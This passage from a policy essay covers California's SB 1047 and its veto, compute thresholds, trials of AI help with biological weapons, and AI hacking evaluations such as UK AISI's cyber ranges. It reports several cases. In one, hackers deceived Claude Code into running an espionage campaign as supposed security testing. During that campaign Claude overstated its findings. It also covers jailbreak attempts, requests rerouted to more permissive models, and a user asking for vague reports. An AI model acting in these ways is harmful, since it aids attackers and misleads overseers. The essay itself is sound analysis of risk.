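California came much closer to passing a law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in February 2024. The state senate approved an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the legislature passed the final text at the end of August. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered versions of those models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, with at least 3 x 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

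The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially helped someone to cause it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
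- other harms of comparable severity

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, another version of the uplift test.

The third kind of harm included harm by AI systems acting on their own, which both federal proposals had left out. The bill did not count replication itself as a critical harm but treated it as a warning sign. A "safety incident" included the escape of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report one. A reporting rule based on risk fits the danger well, because a copy running on someone else's computer may do no damage at first.

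Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against intruders, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down quickly. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, whereas Russell's 2023 proposal to the Senate would have covered every copy. The narrower duty would not have required companies to recall open-weight models, which is impossible. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and add appropriate safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

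The bill required no licence and let developers make the first judgement themselves. It relied on yearly outside audits, protection for employees who reported problems, and lawsuits by the state's attorney general as checks. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model just above the bill's cost minimum, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

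### The arguments and the veto

Supporters said the bill required little of companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page defending the bill, said that almost all start-ups fell below the cost minimum and that leading developers already did similar testing under their voluntary commitments. Bengio backed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher. Wiener's main argument, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, was that society has a habit of waiting for a technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands".

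CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill, saying that it would have stifled innovation and put California's position as its global hub at risk. Open-weight developers worried about the duty of care because it extended to copies that other people had modified cheaply, which a developer cannot supervise. Supporters replied that a company could still publish its weights after testing the model and finding the risk reasonable. But MIRI had advised treating any open-weight model as though it had no trained-in refusals. By that standard, a model with dangerous abilities might never qualify for open release.

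Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

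The complaint about context is convincing for AI that sorts job applications or guides medical decisions, where the danger comes from how the AI is used, but less convincing for the dangers SB 1047 covered. A chatbot sold for writing emails can also answer questions about pathogens, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control where people use it. The call for evidence was more convincing in 2024, when the science of testing was at an early stage. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five proposals, including SB 1047 and the Senate framework, and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks.

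Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and thought that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. A year later the state adopted SB 53, a less comprehensive law.

### What the compute thresholds would have caught

Newsom's objection about size is easiest to judge with examples, such as three hypothetical models trained from scratch. The first is a general-purpose model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing power. The second is a biology model trained mainly on DNA and protein sequences with 5 x 10^23 operations. The third is an efficient general-purpose model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations. The last two each cost well under $100 million.

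| Invented model | Executive Order 14110 | Senate framework | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 2 x 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Biology, 5 x 10^23 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient general, 5 x 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the executive order covers the biology model, because it sets a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. The Senate framework named bioengineering models but covered them only above 10^26 operations, and this one would need 200 times as much computation to qualify. ESM3, a real protein model from 2024, would have fallen short by a factor of about 100. Newsom was therefore right that SB 1047 would miss small specialised models, though the legislature could have fixed that by copying the executive order's lower threshold.

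The efficient model is a harder problem. MIRI cited an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match the first model after eight months, and 5 x 10^25 after sixteen. The third model could be as capable and dangerous as the first, yet none of the three sets of rules would apply to it. SB 1047 would have covered it only if its developer had spent those 5 x 10^25 operations on fine-tuning a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million.

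Lower thresholds would catch more of these models, along with many harmless ones. MIRI hoped that capability thresholds would eventually replace compute thresholds, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. Compute thresholds are still workable for duties that begin before training, such as notifying officials and securing the weights, but they are a poor measure of whether the finished model is dangerous.

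Any fixed threshold would also need frequent revision. The December bill would have required the Commerce Department to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. At MIRI's rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to an eighth in that time. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the bill's $100 million minimum would have stayed in place and risen with inflation, even as the same abilities became cheaper to build.

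## Does AI help people make biological weapons?

The Senate bill of December 2024 would have had officials compare what a person can do with and without a frontier model. Researchers had already made that comparison for biological weapons in two trials published in January 2024, and neither found a clear effect. Models have improved greatly since then. They now give beginners a large advantage on written tests, but the advantage was modest at best in the largest laboratory trial.

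### The trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers, run by the American research organisation RAND. Twelve teams of three each planned a biological attack on paper for one of four invented groups, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

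The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 64 per cent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to use. One chatbot refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking the answers.

RAND ran three extra teams with unusual backgrounds. Two knew little about biology or chatbots and scored near the bottom despite having AI. The third, skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, got the highest score of all, but its biology came mostly from published papers, and only four experts scored its plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to a chatbot.

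OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), used more people and much shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of an attack. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete method.

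On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI described the effect as "at most a mild uplift".

### What a null result leaves open

Chance could plausibly explain a result that isn't statistically significant. The effect may still be real, though, because a small trial can detect only large effects. By the usual 95 per cent standard, RAND's published scores are compatible with a chatbot making a plan anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. The exercise could therefore rule out a large improvement but not a moderate one.

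OpenAI's result also depended on a statistical correction. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, should expect one on average. OpenAI made many comparisons, so it followed common practice and required stronger evidence for each. It acknowledged in a footnote, however, that a test of total accuracy alone would have given a significant result. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics had objected to the correction for this reason. The correction protects against false alarms, but OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real effect may be far worse in a search for dangers.

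Both trials measured planning and access to information, and neither involved laboratory work. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much dangerous material was already online. Yet Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.02 per cent, and the median number of deaths was zero. OpenAI inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information.

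This was roughly the situation when American lawmakers were writing their proposals. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, called the threat of AI-powered biological catastrophes "largely speculative" in August of that year, but still wanted better safeguards. In July, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had begun to study whether GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

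### Models overtake virologists on paper

In 2025 researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists usually learn the answers on the job. The best model did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions from the experts' own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*).

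This weakened the argument that models could only repeat what was in textbooks. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer model, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

The leading companies became more cautious in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models. In the company's own small trials, the model had given beginners notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online.

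Anthropic's decision came 22 months after Amodei told senators that models might supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger through its tests, which was enough to trigger the extra safeguards under the companies' safety frameworks. The decision doesn't prove Amodei right, because failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one.

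It has since become uncertain whether AI could help experts as well as beginners. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it restricts a wide range of biological questions on the most capable ones.

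### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested whether beginners could use the knowledge in the models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming and design tasks. The ten used several leading models of mid-2025 for some tasks and only the internet for others, alternating between the two, while each of the 47 worked under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

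Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that AI made beginners "4.16 times more accurate". That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

| Test | Beginners with internet | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
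| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular biology test | Not given here | 25% | 33% |

Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which there were expert scores. AI did not improve beginners' scores on one long virology task, perhaps because everyone had received the most important scientific paper at the start. The models often did better alone than beginners did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 per cent, about twice as much as beginners using them.

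The effect is large, but only ten people did the written part, so the study is weak evidence of how beginners in general would do. Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly worked. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because at least one of the tests leaves out openly hazardous questions, so the models had less to refuse than they would if someone asked for help making a weapon.

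### Beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and who had only the internet. The companies' filters for dangerous questions were switched off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

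The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so.

Such low numbers make the comparison weak. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The smaller 2024 studies had the same problem.

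The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55 per cent succeeded. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners using those models.

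The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial. Walsh had warned in 2024 that company-funded studies would face suspicions of a conflict of interest. The trial's researchers registered their main measure before they started, and the funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

### Why the results differ

Both 2026 studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI can't explain the difference in their results. One reason for the difference is that experts write the test questions. A well-written question already contains the relevant facts in the right technical language, while a beginner in a laboratory first has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues add that beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

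Scoring also matters, because a test gives credit for each correct answer, while a laboratory procedure fails if one essential step fails. Even with AI, the beginners in the computer study gave fully correct answers less than a fifth of the time. Many questions gave no credit for partly correct answers, but someone that unreliable would still struggle to finish a long procedure.

People also use only part of what a model can offer. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better than the people they were helping. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. More practice with AI may close some of this gap, but the participants who used the models most did no better in the one task where Hong and colleagues could check.

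### The argument about hands-on skill

The main objection to fears about AI and biological weapons is that making them depends on tacit skill, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Someone can read a good description of healthy cells and still fail to recognise them under a microscope. If this skill is the main barrier, a model that can explain everything in the literature does little to lower it. The laboratory trial gives the objection some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

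Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes the objection seriously but expects that future systems could act as a "lab coach", teaching specialised skills and working out what went wrong, so that a novice would no longer need an experienced colleague. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest that models already have much of the knowledge this requires, but don't yet show that they can teach it.

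Another reply is that part of the barrier in the laboratory trial was missing or false information. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Relative to expectations, the AI group did worst on more intellectual work, where the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current AI could do.

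The trial was also easier than real life because participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that AI has not yet removed these physical barriers. He says he would change his assessment if there were proof that AI had substantially reduced the practical experience needed for dangerous work, or if someone without advanced training used it to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert.

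Current evidence suggests that a lack of tacit skill slows beginners considerably. This is less reassuring than it was in 2024, and it is no reassurance about people who already have the skill.

### How much a partial gain matters

Modest gains at several steps can combine into a larger one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.24 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 60 per cent at two of the steps, the overall chance rises to 0.97 per cent.

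The risk has risen fourfold, but more than 99 in 100 attempts still fail. People can quote either figure, depending on whether they want to alarm or reassure. Which figure matters more depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded. The expected number of successes rises from 0.02 to 0.1 with ten attempts, and from about two to about ten with a thousand. The example assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody retries a failed step, although a determined attacker could do so.

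Righetti made this kind of calculation with estimates drawn from past attacks, surveys and interviews with experts. He considered only lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers produce plans that an expert panel would call satisfactory. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

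These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's range for the higher probability is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their middle estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. A larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts also expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed certain tests.

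No published trial has shown AI reaching the level in Righetti's scenario. RAND's teams produced no satisfactory plan. The counts in the Active Site trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, are consistent with AI having raised the completion rate by perhaps seven percentage points, but not by ten, and the tasks were easier than making a real weapon. Both trials used models that are now well out of date, so they don't show whether current models have reached that level.

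### Five cases from real use

Until September 2026, almost all the public evidence came from tests and forecasts. Anthropic then described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

- A platform gave researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude a hidden way to use it. One request was for help with a grant application, linked to a military institute, for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic's filter blocked it.
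- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they gave limited, mostly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filter let it through.
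- A researcher built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated purpose was medical, but some of the molecules could cause harm.
- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

Anthropic banned the accounts. The platform's operator was back within days, and its developer later changed the service so that biology questions Claude might refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

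Anthropic described the cases as evidence of research with both peaceful and harmful uses, linked to states that worry it, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. It also examined 30 days of activity connected with such states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

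The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its account. It also described only what it had detected, which may leave out the most careful users. Even so, the cases raise a problem that the trials did not address. The trials mostly tested whether AI could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, but these users already had training, colleagues and laboratories. AI saved them time, which is hard to measure as uplift and hard to prevent, since someone developing a vaccine may ask the same question. Anthropic concluded that filters alone can't separate the two kinds of user and that it should offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has checked.

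### Models trained on biological data

The concern with specialised biological models, such as those trained on genetic sequences, is that they may help experts create something new, whereas chatbots mainly spread existing knowledge to more people.

In the best-known example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, reported in September 2025 that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the work in August 2026. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, and took a well-studied natural virus as a template. They built nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory and 16 worked, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society.

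Asimov Press explains in *AI-Designed Phages* that a whole genome is much harder to design than a single protein because its parts have to work together and one wrong change can disable it. The result also has medical promise, because a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not.

The New York Times (2026) reported that these viruses pose no threat to people because they all resemble a virus that can infect only bacteria. A beginner could not have made them. Specialists chose the template, prepared the models and tested the results, and about 19 in 20 designs failed. The experiment showed for the first time that AI can write a working viral genome, but it did not show whether the same approach would work for the more complicated viruses that infect people.

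Scientists at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities warned in 2026 that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). They were particularly worried about training models on data that connect a virus's genes with how it behaves in the real world. When Righetti added AI that helps to discover new dangerous viruses to his scenario, the expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, though this part of his model has the least evidence behind it.

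### What security experts believe

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners, with support from the Future of Life Institute. They responded between late April and mid-July 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent thought AI already increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was the help AI could give to less skilled groups and states.

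The share who believed the danger had already arrived is less clear. A contributor to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* put it at 70 per cent and said another 33 per cent expected the danger within two to three years. These figures add up to 103 per cent, so at least one is wrong or some people chose both answers.

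The same contributor was surprised by how much the security experts agreed with one another, and had found much less agreement among people who build biological models or work in laboratories. Security experts know more about who might want a biological weapon, but laboratory scientists can better judge how hard it would be to make one.

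## How much has AI changed cyberattacks?

Researchers can study hacking more directly than biological weapons, because they can build a computer network and let a model attack it. In May 2024, the best models could solve a little more than half of a set of hacking exercises for secondary school students. In November 2026, one model broke into a well-protected imitation of a company's network in every attempt, at a typical cost of $168. Recorded harm has grown much less than the models' hacking ability, although British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

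### What hackers did with AI in 2024

Early evidence of how hackers used chatbots came from the companies that ran them. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, published in February 2024 with research by OpenAI, described five groups linked to governments, one each from Russia, North Korea and Iran, and two from China. The Russian hackers asked about satellite and radar technology. The North Koreans looked for foreign experts on their country and drafted text probably meant for deceptive emails. Others translated technical papers or looked for mistakes in their own code.

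Microsoft concluded that these groups were using AI as "another productivity tool". The two companies closed the groups' accounts. They had seen no significant attack that used the models they monitored, and no particularly novel technique. However, they could see only what happened on their own services, so they would have missed anyone running an open-weight model privately.

The month before, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI* noted that the forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during that time. The NCSC wanted to keep that assumption under review, because a breakthrough could change how easily attackers write malicious software and exploit unknown flaws.

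In April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI agent on 15 software flaws that were already public but that some users had not yet fixed. The researchers reproduced the flaws on isolated computers and gave the agent the published description of each. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent) when it used GPT-4, and none when it used any of nine other models.

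The 87 per cent figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries succeeded. On a single try, GPT-4 succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The higher figure is fair if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, but the lower one is fairer if the defender is alert. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the flaws (7 per cent), even with five tries at each. It correctly identified a third of the flaws but could rarely exploit the ones it found.

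Fang and colleagues estimated that their AI agent cost $8.80 per successful attack, compared with $25 for a human expert. They assumed an expert would take half an hour at $50 an hour, without timing any, so the saving is uncertain. The main finding, that the agent can exploit published flaws, is more robust. Many organisations take weeks or months to install fixes, and a cheap agent with this ability makes those delays more dangerous.

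UK AISI's first results, in May, were less impressive. Of the 12 university-level exercises, the models made progress only on some of those that involved working out what a finished program does. Officials in 2024 therefore expected AI to make existing kinds of attack more common and more effective, while people still did the difficult parts.

### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from studying the targets to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The hackers had deceived Claude into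 treating the work as legitimate security testing.

The hackers in Microsoft's report had asked a chatbot for help but carried out the attacks themselves. In this case, the agent carried out the attacks while people supervised it. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns.

During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish enough technical evidence for outsiders to verify its estimate of Claude's share of the work.

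### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model could find complex flaws, but that they worried most about its ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one. Combining them matters because modern software has several layers of protection, so a single flaw often gives an attacker only a limited foothold. Earlier, GPT-4, working without published descriptions of the flaws, had identified five but exploited only one of them.

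Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports a free operating system that runs much of the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic later widened access. In August, it announced a $35 million fund for open-source software and said that a successor to the model was available in its security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

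UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on exercises and on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

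A newer version of Mythos Preview did better within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The new version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a real target. The model began with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

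UK AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate would make the tasks eight times as long and the second about 34 times as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. It is hard to say by how much, because the test set contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

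Results also depend on how much computation the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computation used during a test improved results by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. A model may therefore fail a test because the testers allowed too little computation.

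### Zero Energy

UK AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review its security design. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

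AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
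| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded twelve times in a row, which by the usual statistical standard is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent. Even at that rate, an attacker could afford to try again after a failure.

The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer". The NCSC responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

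The test still left out much of what protects a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists the main limits:

- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.
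- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations use cloud services.
- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.

The configuration error weakens the result as evidence about breaking in from outside, but it does not explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The range also lacked the clutter of a real network, which could make an attack harder or easier. A larger network gives an attacker more to work through, but forgotten old systems and careless users often provide an easy way in. UK AISI also expected that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

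The absence of defenders is probably the most important limit, because fifteen hours gives a security team time to notice an intruder and cut off its access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, suggests that hiding remains a weakness. The model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for evading detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 per cent.

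Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. UK AISI, by contrast, judged that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second criterion. The two assessments may differ because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and a network with good settings but no staff is only partly hardened.

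### Who can use these abilities

Most people cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra in the form that UK AISI tested. The public versions refuse many hacking requests, and OpenAI monitors accounts for misuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts could still succeed. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, though, and OpenAI may close the account after the first few.

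Open-weight models have no such monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best ones matched leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. They were also cheaper to run. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

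If that gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027. UK AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Even so, defenders who want to use the interval have to plan for it to last only months.

### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

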